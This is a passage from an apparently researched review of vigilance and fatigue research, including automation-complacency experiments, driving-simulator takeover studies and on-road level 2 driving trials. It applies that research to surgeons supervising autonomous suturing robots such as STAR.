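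Researchers have argued about the first two causes since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory found growing reluctance and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found poorer discrimination. The pace of the tasks may explain much of the conflict. Broadbent later concluded that discrimination suffers when events come quickly and reluctance grows when they come slowly. In 1979, Parasuraman limited the loss of discrimination to fast tasks in which people have to compare each event with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. It found that discrimination fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale, and that it fell in some slow tasks too.

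Some of that fall in discrimination may be an artefact. People in these experiments make so few false alarms that the rate can hardly drop. If they become more reluctant to report a target, only their hits fall, and the standard formulas treat this as a loss of discrimination. Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who also devised the resource-control theory, demonstrated the problem in 2016 by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. For one group, they included words for creatures without four legs as lures, to produce more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures alone, they found growing reluctance but no loss of discrimination. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think that rejecting loss of discrimination altogether goes too far.

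A study of surgeons would face the same difficulty. Surgeons supervising a good robot would probably stop it without cause only a few times, so counting the bad stitches they missed would not show why they missed them. Researchers could instead ask surgeons to rate how doubtful each stitch looks.

If Broadbent's rule holds for surgery, surgeons watching STAR work at its slow pace are more likely to become reluctant to flag bad stitches than to get worse at spotting them, and their attention could lapse at any pace.

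### Watching an automated system for failures

Unlike a person watching Mackworth's clock, who does all the detecting, a supervisor of automation usually watches a system that works and needs to notice when it doesn't. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

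After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Both groups had worked for the same time, so time on task alone can't explain the difference. Parasuraman and colleagues call the poorer detection complacency, but constant reliability is also more monotonous, so boredom could have contributed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied.

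The participants in that experiment met repeated failures. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail just once in a 30-minute session. This is closer to supervising a mature surgical robot, which might go wrong once in several operations. More participants caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, whether they were monitoring a simple task or a complex one alongside other work. When they monitored the complex task by itself, they caught the failure equally well early and late.

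These two experiments used pilots' tasks, so applying their results to surgeons is a guess. Together, they suggest that a surgeon who only watches a complicated scene might stay attentive for half an hour. Attention would be more likely to lapse if the surgeon were also teaching a trainee, or if the robot's work were so simple to follow that it held no interest, as may be true of SRT-H.

Half an hour is short for surgery, but Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students work on a simulation of four drones for two hours, with the workload kept low to encourage passive fatigue. In the harder of the two main tasks, the automation marked tanks in a photograph as enemies. The student had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse a strike, and friendly tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun length. These decisions came up about once every two minutes, roughly STAR's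 pace. The automation was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. By coincidence, those rates are close to STAR's first-attempt success rates on phantoms and in pigs.

Accuracy on the tank task fell over the two hours, and it fell more with the less reliable automation. This experiment suggests that a robot that performs as STAR did in pigs would be harder to supervise well for two hours than one that performs as it did on phantoms, even though its frequent errors give the supervisor more to do. The students also agreed with the automation less often as time went on. They would have agreed more often if they had become complacent, or if tiredness had led them to save effort by accepting whatever the machine proposed. Students who felt more distressed did worse when the task was demanding.

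Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) ran even longer sessions in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Their participants supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted almost half of the time, and they became less able to stay focused on the task over the session. However, reaction times "generally decreased across the four hours", which would mean that participants responded faster towards the end. Practice could explain this, and so could the system's alerts for some events.

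Distraction did not always lower performance. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the second-best was distracted for almost a third of it and scored only 1% lower. He switched back to the task often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, a thesis on the same kind of mission, found, however, that operators who directed more attention to the task performed better on average. It also describes operators keeping themselves much busier than the mission required.

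A surgeon could copy the second-best performer only if the robot's problems lasted until the surgeon noticed them. Looking up every minute or two would be enough to catch STAR's prompts, but to catch a silent failure the surgeon would have to time the glances to the stitches.

### Hancock's objection

Hancock argues that laboratories produce much of the decrement through the displays they use. According to Wohleber et al.'s summary of his 2013 paper, typical displays bore people and take away their sense of control, which real workplaces need not do. Other sceptics point out that people with monitoring jobs often get breaks that experimenters forbid.

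In one simulation of drone control, participants missed more threat warnings as a session of about half an hour went on. In a follow-up, participants could destroy each threat they found with a mouse click, and the decline disappeared. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews work from the 1960s in which Adams and colleagues used complex displays with 6 to 36 possible signal locations. They found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed plenty of signals throughout. Complexity doesn't always prevent a decline, however. Jerison's participants had three displays to watch, and their performance began to decline from the first signal.

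The oldest reply to Hancock is that radar observers on wartime patrol were missing submarines before anyone studied the problem in a laboratory, even though the war gave them a real reason to keep watching. Their case isn't a clean test, because long flights may also have left them short of sleep. The drone study by Wohleber et al. adds some support, since its participants had several kinds of task and could act on what they saw, but still got worse at the hardest one. However, they were students working for course credit, which is close to the kind of imposed watch Hancock has in mind.

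Klein and Feltmate mention that even jumping spiders respond less as a watch goes on, and that caffeine reduces the effect. People's resentment of a dull experiment is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decrement.

The reply most relevant to surgery came from Joel Warm and his colleagues, who argued that automation makes a decrement more likely, however good the display, because it turns an operator who controls a process into one who supervises it. Hancock may well be right that boredom and a loss of control cause the decline, but a surgeon who watches a robot sew has also given up control, so the same causes could apply in surgery. Hancock's objection is a stronger argument against using clock tests to predict the size of the decline than against expecting one at all.

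### From a clock face to living tissue

Moving bowel gives a surgeon much more to look at than a pointer on a dial, but that probably matters less than how long the signs of a problem stay visible. In Broadbent's summary of the early research, detection of signals that remain in view doesn't decline over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites evidence that detection improves as signals last longer, up to about four seconds. Detection of blood spreading over the tissue should therefore decline less than detection of a badly aimed needle, unless the misplaced stitch is still clearly visible after the robot has tightened the thread.

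The timing of stitches also helps the supervisor. People do better when events come at regular intervals, because they can relax in between and look up when the next one is due. A surgeon can likewise relax between stitches and look up when the needle approaches. But a problem that arises between stitches, such as a tool pressing on a neighbouring loop of bowel, would occur while the surgeon is relaxing.

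Surgeons are experts, and some evidence suggests that expertise protects against declining performance during a watch. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could do one kind of detection task almost without effort. Performance on that task then stayed stable for the whole watch, while performance on tasks that still needed deliberate attention declined. An experienced surgeon may recognise a bad stitch in healthy bowel almost without effort. The judgement probably takes deliberate attention again when the tissue is swollen, the image is two-dimensional, and the tool is at an angle no human hand would hold it.

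Counting on a surgeon's stronger motivation would be unwise, given the example of the radar crews and Mackworth's failure to improve performance by urging people on. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* also notes that even highly motivated people struggled to avoid mistakes on clock tests of more than two hours. Motivation doesn't prevent lapses, but it could change the kind of mistake a surgeon makes. A surgeon who dreads a leak has good reason to repeat a stitch at the slightest doubt, which would counteract a growing reluctance to intervene.

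The largest difference may be in how often errors occur, and this will change as the robots improve. A 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun covers the relevant range. Every two seconds people saw a row of six discs, and had to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc varied from 2%, not far above what a mature robot's error rate might be, to 36%, close to STAR's error rate in pigs. When larger discs were rarer, people made fewer hits and fewer false alarms, so they had become more reluctant to report one, and this reluctance grew more over time. Their ability to tell when a disc was larger did not decline as the task went on.

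If surgeons respond in the same way, they will be slower to believe that a more reliable robot has made a mistake. This is partly reasonable, because a doubtful-looking stitch from a reliable robot is more likely to be fine. Craig's analysis of 30 published studies suggests that much of the growing reluctance arises because people begin by expecting too many signals and then adjust their reports to the true rate. A surgeon who knows the robot's record from the start would have less adjusting to do, and might show a smaller decline in the first half hour than a volunteer who has to learn the rate by watching.

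The effects of early experience seem to last. In several studies, people who trained with frequent signals detected more signals in a later test than people who trained with rare ones, whether signals in that test were frequent or rare. Surgeons who learn on today's error-prone robots may supervise the next generation of robots better than colleagues who never see a robot fail.

Rare errors are also hard to study. If one stitch in a hundred is bad, a researcher would need about 240 hours of suturing at the pace of the pig trials to observe 50 bad stitches. Molloy and Parasuraman's design could avoid this problem, because each surgeon would need only one planted fault, placed early in the row of stitches for half of the group and late for the other half.

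## Driving-simulator experiments on fatigue and takeover

Researchers who study automated cars plant faults similarly. They seat a driver in a simulator, let the software drive for up to about an hour, and then present a problem the driver has to solve. A volunteer in a clock test only has to report a signal, but the driver has to take back control of a moving car and avoid a crash, which is closer to what a surgeon has to do when a vessel starts to bleed beside the robot's stitches.

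### Watching the road or waiting for a request

Automated cars have levels from 0 to 5, as surgical robots do, though the two scales don't match. At level 2, partial automation, the driver has to watch the road and the system constantly and step in at once if something goes wrong, so a tired driver may fail to notice a problem. At level 3, conditional automation, the driver may look away, even to read or play a game, but must take over when the car requests it. The car sounds an alarm to make the request, but a tired driver may respond slowly or badly.

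The operator of STAR answers the robot's prompts, like a level 3 driver, and watches for failures the robot doesn't report, like a level 2 driver. Supervising an autonomous phase is mostly level 2 work, because the robot's worst errors may be the ones it doesn't detect. Most takeover experiments, however, test level 3 driving.

Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, divide a takeover into three changes. The driver has to look and listen in the right direction, get hands and feet into position, and start thinking about the traffic. Tiredness or reluctance to stop playing a game can interfere with these changes. Researchers therefore measure both how quickly drivers respond and how well they drive afterwards, and the two measures don't always agree.

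### When drivers begin to look tired

Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, compared 60 drivers in four groups of 15. Half had slept normally and half had slept about five hours. In each half, one group drove by hand and the other let the car drive. *Tiredness and level 3*, a fuller account of the experiment by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), describes how trained observers watched each driver's face through an infrared camera. For one minute in every five, they counted signs such as yawns, staring and slow blinks, and turned the count into a score from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired). At a score of 3, the start of moderate tiredness, drivers were closing their eyes for half a second to a second at a time.

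| Time until half of the group looked moderately tired | Driving by hand | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Normal night's sleep | Not within the hour | About 35 min |
| About five hours' sleep | About 40 min | About 20 min |

Drivers in the automated groups had nothing to do. The researchers told them they didn't have to watch constantly, because the car would request a takeover whenever it needed one. Some closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

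The top row of the table gives the fairest comparison because both groups had slept normally and drove at similar times of day, so automation alone seems to have made the difference. The bottom row is harder to interpret because the sleep-deprived drivers also drove in the evening, through simulated darkness. The observers were counting signs of sleepiness, so they would have scored a wide-eyed driver who had stopped paying attention as alert. Passive fatigue, in the sense of lost engagement, could therefore have begun earlier than these times suggest.

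At STAR's average pace in artificial bowel, the operator would reach about the fifteenth of 24 stitches after 35 minutes. STAR's operator has more to do than these drivers did, so the comparison would better fit a later, more reliable robot.

UDV concludes that a level 3 drive should last no longer than 15 minutes if the driver has nothing else to do. This cautious limit is based on a rise between minutes 10 and 15 in scores of how tired drivers looked, not on a point at which they began to fail at taking over. The same experiment's results on what drivers could still do were more encouraging.

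Fatigue set in after roughly the same time in other experiments. In one hour-long automated drive, a quarter of the drivers whom researchers had encouraged to become tired showed strong signs of fatigue or fell asleep, mostly between minutes 20 and 40. Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, found that drivers felt more fatigued after 50 minutes of automation with nothing to do than after driving manually or while doing a memory task in the automated car. Signs of sleepiness appeared in 80% of participants, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. These times are all much shorter than the several hours that Desmond and Hancock suggested for passive fatigue.

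Signs of tiredness don't show that a driver's performance has declined. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, measured performance during the drive. Their 48 participants drove for an hour, half of them with automation, and had to press the brake whenever a picture appeared at the side of the screen, about once a minute. Between minutes 30 and 40, the drivers using automation took 1.77 seconds on average to respond, compared with 1.41 for the manual drivers. The drivers using automation also responded in time to only 81% of the pictures, compared with 93% for the manual drivers.

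The paper describes a decline that starts at about 40 minutes, but the difference disappeared between minutes 40 and 50 and returned in the last ten minutes. One possible reason is that drivers pulled over every ten minutes to fill in a questionnaire, and Mackworth's followers had found that even 30-second interruptions help. The researchers also recorded alpha waves, a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity that tends to strengthen as people tire. On a monotonous road, these were stronger with automation in the same two periods, but automation made no difference on a varied route with towns and tunnels. The published statistics give the same test value for periods that differed and periods that did not, so the brain-wave result deserves less weight than the reaction times.

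Fatigue may also come and go. In the doctoral thesis *Merging psychology and technology*, Coyne (2025) used physiological recordings to follow drivers through a long automated drive and found that fatigue peaked repeatedly, with short recoveries in between. This would help explain an effect that appears, vanishes and reappears. An experiment with a single takeover at minute 50 could also test one driver at a peak and another during a recovery, which would make a real effect of fatigue harder to detect.

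### Speed and quality at takeover

At the end of the drive in the Vogelpohl experiment, heavy rain began and the automated car requested a takeover with a sound and a symbol. About five seconds later, the car in front braked from 120 to 80 km/h. Drivers in the manual groups heard a warning at the same moment. UDV reports how long it took until 90% of the tired automated drivers had completed each step:

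- looking at the road: 1 second
- hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals: 3 to 4 seconds
- switching the automation off: 6 to 7 seconds
- first glances at the mirror and the speedometer: 12 to 15 seconds

The tired drivers were quick to look up and fairly quick to take control, but some drove for several seconds before checking what was beside them or how fast they were going, and they made these checks up to six seconds later than manual drivers did. Measuring only the time they took to take control would have missed most of the delay. The equivalent in an operating room would be a surgeon who promptly stops the robot and takes hold of the instruments, but needs longer to work out which stitch the robot had reached and where the blood is coming from.

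The late checks did little harm. UDV found that, with enough warning, tired drivers handled the situation about as well as manual drivers. Vogelpohl and colleagues add that drivers with automation more often stayed behind the braking car instead of overtaking it. That may have been sensible for drivers who didn't yet know whether the next lane was free.

Two experiments from overlapping research teams tested whether drivers are less able to take over after a boring task than after an interesting one. Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues, in *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, gave 56 BMW employees two automated drives each. On one drive, they watched letters change on a tablet every 10 to 15 seconds and touched the screen when a "p" appeared. On the other, they answered quiz questions. After 25 minutes, the car requested a takeover because of an accident ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

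The letter task made drivers sleepier, as measured by self-report and camera, but the quiz did not. The choice of task had no detectable effect on takeover. Drivers took 2.65 seconds to respond to the accident after the letter task and 3.14 seconds after the quiz. For the sensor failure, they took 2.47 and 2.31 seconds. Steering and braking were also similar, and there was one crash after each task. The researchers suggested that an effect might appear in a longer drive.

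Jarosch, Bellem and Bengler then tested a longer drive in *Effects of Task-Induced Fatigue in Prolonged Conditional Automated Driving* (2019). They gave each of 73 drivers either a quiz or a monotonous monitoring task and requested a takeover after 50 minutes. This time, the drivers with the monotonous task took over less well. The hour-long drive mentioned earlier counts against a simple threshold between 25 and 50 minutes at which fatigue begins to impair takeovers. In that drive, drivers whom the researchers had encouraged to tire took over just as well after 60 minutes as drivers who had kept themselves alert with activities of their choice.

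The term "monitoring task" can also mislead, because drivers in the 25-minute experiment monitored letters on a tablet instead of the road while the car drove itself. Surgeons watch the tissue that will need attention in an emergency, so they should have less to catch up on than a driver who looks up from a tablet.

In *The Influence of Driver Fatigue on Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Kreuzmair, Gold and Meyer tried to produce more extreme fatigue. Their 22 drivers had slept an average of 4.3 hours and started at six in the morning. An observer requested a takeover each time a driver reached a new stage of tiredness, from alert to falling asleep. In the harder of two traffic situations, the average takeover time fell from 2.97 seconds in alert drivers to 1.75 in fatigued ones. Fatigue is unlikely to have made them faster, since they had already practised the same takeover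 once or twice by the time they were tired. The researchers accept that this practice may have hidden an effect of fatigue.

Only six of the 83 takeovers came as a driver was falling asleep. The average time in the harder situation rose to 3.17 seconds at that stage, and one driver needed 6.67 seconds to get their hands on the wheel. These cases hint at a steep decline near sleep but are too few to establish it. The paper's abstract mentions a correlation between fatigue and takeover performance, but the paper concludes that the design couldn't demonstrate that fatigue had an influence.

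So many of the results are weak probably because the alarm wakes the driver. In the 25-minute experiment by Jarosch and colleagues, blinks grew longer during the letter task and then shortened after the takeover request. If a loud sound restores enough alertness for a few seconds of driving, experiments with alarms will underestimate how much fatigue matters when no alarm sounds.

Whether a driver's hands and eyes are free can matter more than how tired the driver is. In their review, Jarosch and colleagues found clear practical effects only for tasks that leave the driver physically unable to respond at first. In one road test, drivers who had turned round to search a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds to take over, against 3 to 3.6 seconds for those facing forwards. When a request appeared only as a visual signal, some drivers busy with another visual task overlooked it for a long time.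 The slowest 5% took more than 20 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds in the better condition. A surgeon who has left the console, or who must put something down before taking the controls, would probably lose more time than one who is drowsy but in position. A robot should alert the surgeon with a sound as well as a message on the screen.

### Hazards that nobody announces

Saxby and colleagues, whose 2013 work on task engagement was discussed earlier, tested drivers' responses to a hazard that came without an alarm. To cause passive fatigue, they had one group ride in a fully automated car. To cause active fatigue, they had another group drive through frequent strong gusts of wind. Soon after all the drivers resumed normal manual control, a slow van pulled out in front of them. Only the passively fatigued drivers braked late. Just before the van appeared, they had been steering as steadily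 as anyone, so an observer would have had no reason to think they were unfit to drive.

*Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023) describes a larger experiment of the same kind, with 180 students. For 40 minutes, a third drove by hand, a third steered while the car controlled the speed, and a third let the car do both. The paper calls the middle condition partial automation, but it is closer to cruise control than to level 2. The automation then switched off. Two minutes later, a van appeared at the roadside, and it pulled out three seconds after that.

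Three of the 60 manual drivers failed to brake, compared with 10 of the 60 whose car had controlled the speed and 13 of the 60 whose car had done all the driving. Some of those who didn't brake may have tried to swerve. Among those who did brake, both automation groups were slower to do so than the manual group. But collisions were about equally common in all conditions, with 118 of the 180 drivers hitting the van.

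These drivers still showed the delay two minutes after taking control. Drivers usually need only 2 to 5 seconds to change safely from automated to manual driving, according to *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts*. If attentional capacity shrinks during easy tasks, as Young and Stanton propose, the delay would suggest that it takes minutes to recover. A surgeon who had taken over from the robot and seemed to be operating normally might still react slowly to a sudden bleed.

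The slow braking may have come from lack of practice rather than fatigue. Drivers of the automated cars reported no more tiredness than manual drivers, but they had gone 40 minutes without using the pedals, while the manual drivers had used them throughout. Lack of practice would also explain why drivers who had steered but not braked did nearly as badly as those who had done neither. But the paper cites an earlier experiment in which texting or conversation during the automated phase prevented the slow braking. Neither activity gives any practice with the pedals, so that result favours a loss of alertness. Both explanations could be partly true, and surgeons could face both problems after 40 minutes with their hands off the instruments.

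In these experiments, the automation had already switched off when the van appeared, so they test how drivers cope after a takeover, not whether drivers notice that the automation needs help. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested noticing more directly in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards the car might not detect. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly. They also found the watching demanding and stressful, as people do in laboratory vigilance tasks.

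The missed-hazard task is the closest of the driving tasks to a supervisor's search for a silent failure. Its result agrees with the laboratory evidence, even though drivers watched a much richer scene than a clock face. But the hazards were far more frequent than a mature surgical robot's errors would be, and meeting several in one session regularly reminds drivers why they need to keep watching.

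When an automated car drifts towards the next lane without warning, the driver has only a second or two to correct it, though the error becomes more obvious as it becomes more dangerous. When a surgical robot places a bad stitch without warning, the surgeon can redo it at any time before closing the patient but may have only a brief chance to see it. The surgeon's safety as a supervisor therefore depends less on reacting quickly than the driver's does, and more on noticing the error.

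### Whether automation rests a tired driver

Zhang and colleagues cite a summary of 32 studies in which drivers had a lower mental workload with automation than without it. But the drivers who struggled to stay awake show that easier work isn't necessarily restful.

The students in *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* rated four kinds of fatigue before and after the drive. Full automation reduced the aches and stiffness that come from steering. It made no difference to tiredness, confusion or the wish to rest, all of which rose during the drive in every condition. An autonomous phase would probably relieve a surgeon's shoulders and hands in the same way, but this physical relief may also make surgeons feel more ready to take over than they are.

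The lack of difference in tiredness seems to contradict the German experiment, in which drivers using automation tired much sooner. The results may differ largely because of when the researchers measured fatigue. Saxby and colleagues found that fatigue rose faster with automation but plateaued at about the same level as in manual driving. Observers who rate drivers every five minutes would therefore see the automated group tire first, while a questionnaire at minute 45 would show both groups equally tired.

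In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving*, Neubauer and colleagues (2012) let drivers choose when to use automation, a more direct test of whether it relieves fatigue. Drivers who were tired at the start were more likely to switch it on, but it did not relieve their fatigue. Drivers with the option were also slower to respond to an emergency later. These results occurred even though having the choice might be expected to help drivers rest well, and it gives back some of the control whose loss Hancock blames for the vigilance decrement.

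This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that a tired surgeon can recover by handing the needle to a robot. It's weaker evidence about a surgeon who has just finished a hard hour of dissection, because the drivers' task was already monotonous and automation made it more so. A closer test would tire drivers with an hour of difficult traffic, give some of them 20 minutes of automation and others 20 minutes of easy manual driving, and then compare their responses to the same hazard. Relief from active fatigue might outweigh the first signs of passive fatigue, at least for a while.

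### Quizzes, phone calls and conversation

If drivers tire because they have nothing to do, giving them a task should help, and it usually improves how they feel. The quiz kept BMW's drivers from getting sleepier, and Coyne found in a meta-analysis that tasks unrelated to driving increased physiological arousal during automated drives.

The effects on performance are less consistent. In the experiment with 180 students, one group answered spoken trivia questions for two ten-minute periods, and another talked to the experimenter by phone. Both activities reduced tiredness, and drivers who were still steering kept a steadier course. Neither activity made drivers brake sooner for the van, even though the last period had ended only two minutes earlier. In the earlier experiment, texting and conversation did prevent slow braking. The paper concludes that any benefit for alertness is fragile and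 depends on how researchers deliver the extra task.

*Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* also cites a comparison of a quiz game with a monotonous monitoring task, probably the 50-minute experiment described above. The quiz led drivers to brake sooner for a crashed car in their lane but had no effect on how sleepy they felt. Another experiment found less tiredness but no faster braking. A surgeon's own sense of alertness would therefore be a poor test of whether an extra task had worked.

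A demanding extra task can also interfere with takeover. Jarosch and colleagues reviewed experiments on mainly mental tasks and found mixed results. Such tasks may keep drivers alert enough to respond quickly, or absorb the attention they need to understand the traffic. In one experiment, drivers on a phone call braked faster than drivers with no task, while in another, a 20-question game made no difference. Tasks that occupy the hands are more clearly harmful. In one study, holding a magazine raised the median takeover time from 4.6 to 6.1 seconds.

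UDV suggests that it may make sense to distract drivers on purpose, with a task that the car controls and can presumably switch off when the driver must take over. That could suit level 3 driving, in which the driver is allowed to look away. Spoken trivia would at least let a surgeon keep watching the tissue, but in the simulator it reduced tiredness without improving the response that mattered. Voice prompts about the operation, or short periods of manual control, might work better.

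### Drivers who tire and drivers who don't

Average times hide large differences between drivers. After 50 minutes of automation, almost half of the drivers in the experiment by Coyne and colleagues had to make an effort to stay awake. In the German experiment, sleep-deprived drivers took 3.2 seconds on average to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for rested drivers after a long drive. Vogelpohl and colleagues attribute the slower average to about 30% of the sleep-deprived group. The others responded about as quickly as the rested drivers.

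If three in ten surgeons respond late when short of sleep, the average response time could look acceptable while some patients face a high risk. A hospital that planned for the average surgeon would therefore overlook that risk. It would help to identify the surgeons who respond late beforehand.

Questionnaires can partly predict who will tire. The 180 students had answered questions about their usual habits, such as whether they get drowsy when driving for several hours. Those who described themselves as prone to fatigue became more tired during the drive, and so, more surprisingly, did aggressive drivers. But proneness to fatigue made no more difference under automation than in manual driving, so it doesn't seem to identify people who suffer from automation in particular.

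Self-ratings after the drive were no better at predicting late braking. Drivers who felt more tired had steered less steadily, but they braked about as quickly as the rest. Drivers who reported more confusion, which included daydreaming and being easily distracted, braked slightly faster. The researchers hadn't expected this result, and it may not replicate. The students filled in the questionnaire after meeting the van, so any fright it gave them may also have changed how they remembered the drive.

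In the simulator, drivers' reports of how they felt were a poor guide to how quickly they would respond to an emergency. This bears on the common practice of letting professionals judge their own fitness to continue, because a surgeon may be right about feeling fine and still respond slowly.

### How far a car resembles a surgical robot

A surgical robot can usually stop more safely than a car. In the German experiment, the simulated car slowed to a standstill if the driver had not switched off the automation within ten seconds. In Kreuzmair and colleagues' study, the car began to brake as soon as it requested a takeover. But a car standing in a motorway lane creates a new danger, whereas a robot that pauses between two stitches in healthy bowel can often wait for as long as the surgeon needs.

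*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) systematically reviews research on how much warning drivers need before taking over. A surgical robot that can hold still can often give the surgeon ample time. The 12 to 15 seconds that tired drivers needed to check their surroundings would be a minor delay in an hour of suturing. Designers could therefore have the robot pause whenever it calls the surgeon.

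A pause is much less useful when the problem is in the patient. A torn vessel keeps bleeding while the robot holds its position, and the blood makes the source harder to find. Pausing with the needle halfway through the tissue could also be risky, because the patient's breathing moves the bowel against the tool. And a robot can't pause for an error it hasn't detected, so pausing offers little protection against such errors unless a person is watching.

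The action after a takeover differs even more between drivers and surgeons. In most of the simulated emergencies, drivers simply had to brake or steer round an obstacle, which experienced drivers have practised for years. The hardest thing they had to do was look in a mirror. A surgeon who takes over has to judge whether the tissue is healthy enough to hold another stitch, whether an ooze will stop by itself, and which structure lies under the blood. Null results for steering and braking are therefore only mildly reassuring about surgeons, because fatigue could impair a difficult judgement without affecting a practised movement.

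Researchers score a driver's takeover by how soon the driver touches the wheel, how sharply the car accelerates and whether it hits anything. A surgical version would need to record whether the surgeon found the right vessel, how much blood the patient lost and whether the repair held. A surgeon who waited ten seconds and then clipped the right vessel would have done better than one who reached for the controls at once and clipped the wrong structure.

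The drivers also had no conversation to keep them awake. The German researchers asked them not to use the intercom and to imagine that they were alone in the car. A surgeon works with an anaesthetist, nurses and often a trainee, any of whom may notice the bleeding first or say something that breaks the monotony. This is a reason to expect surgeons to tire more slowly than the drivers did, provided that talking doesn't draw their eyes from the screen.

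Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, which may make it easier to nod off there than beside a patient. Simulated automation is also more dependable than a driver might expect on a real motorway, where Jarosch, Paradies and colleagues have since studied fatigue (*Effects of non-driving related tasks in prolonged conditional automated driving*). The lack of danger is less of a problem for the comparison between automated and manual drivers than for the exact times, because both groups used the same simulator and knew that a crash would have no consequences for them. For surgeons, the finding that monitoring tires people sooner than manual control is therefore more useful than the figure of 35 minutes.

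## Evidence from automated vehicles on real roads

Drivers may stay more alert on a real motorway than in a simulator because a lapse there can kill someone. Researchers can't safely test this by sending a real car towards an obstacle, so they record drivers' heart and brain activity, ask them to respond to harmless signals, and film them. On short drives, people new to automation are about as alert with it as without it by most of these measures. Over weeks of use, drivers pay less attention despite the real danger.

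### Heart rate and response times on the motorway

Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, studied 71 drivers on two highways in Utah. The cars, made by Cadillac, Nissan, Tesla and Volvo, all had level 2 automation, which the driver has to supervise. None of the drivers had used such a system before, and all had slept at least six hours. In each car, they drove four sessions of about 20 minutes, two by hand and two with the automation on, with brief rests between sessions.

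The researchers used heart rate to measure arousal, and the variation in time between successive heartbeats to measure mental demand. This variation tends to fall when a task gets harder. They also taped a small motor to each driver's arm that buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a switch as quickly as possible after each buzz. None of the three measures differed significantly between manual and automated driving, in either younger or late-middle-aged drivers.

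Averaged over the four cars, responses to the buzz were 16 milliseconds slower with automation in the younger group and 12 milliseconds slower in the older group. These differences are far smaller than the third of a second by which automation slowed drivers late in the simulator experiment by Zhang and colleagues, although the tasks were different. Lohani and colleagues also report what they call extreme statistical evidence for no effect. However, they compared a model without automation to one in which its effect could vary with age and type of car, so the result is evidence against that whole set of possible effects and weaker evidence against a small overall slowing.

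The drives were probably too short to produce much passive fatigue. Rested drivers in the German simulator took about 35 minutes to look moderately tired, and these sessions ended after 20. The test would also have kept drivers busy, since they had to press a switch at each buzz, about every four seconds, or about 270 times in an 18-minute recording. Having a research assistant beside them and driving an unfamiliar car may also have kept them alert. Afterwards, the drivers tended to disagree that automation had made the trip boring or let them daydream. The study is good evidence that drivers new to a car can supervise it for 20 minutes without becoming less alert, but it didn't test longer drives.

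Brain recordings are consistent with these results. In an earlier pilot, Lohani and colleagues had 28 young people who were new to partially automated cars drive three of them. Automation made no difference to the drivers' alpha waves or theta waves, a rhythm researchers use to gauge mental effort.

Other road studies did find differences, but in opposite directions. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* cites a study by Biondi and colleagues in which drivers' heart rates were lower when a Tesla drove itself on a freeway than when they drove it by hand. The AAA Foundation (2023), a US road-safety research group, tested drivers before and after six to eight weeks with a level 2 car. A signal-response test showed signs of higher workload with automation, and the Foundation suggests that drivers may have been paying more attention to the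 road.

A slow response in such a test is hard to interpret because, as Lohani and colleagues point out, people respond more slowly both when they have too much to do and when they are drowsy. The AAA Foundation's drivers could therefore have been working harder or losing alertness. Heart rate helps distinguish the two, because it should rise with stress and fall with drowsiness.

McWilliams and Ward list 20 papers on vigilance in partially automated driving, but only two report studies on real roads. One study followed 22 people for an hour, and the other followed 10 for about 13 minutes. Only the hour-long drive was long enough for the fatigue seen in simulators to develop.

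### Drivers who get used to automation

Researchers have observed drivers for much longer by lending them cars fitted with cameras. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes the trial, in which ten people drove a Volvo with level 2 automation for a month. At first, they were about as attentive with the automation as without it, which fits the results from Utah. By the end of the month, according to figures that the institute later corrected, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, while using it. They were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

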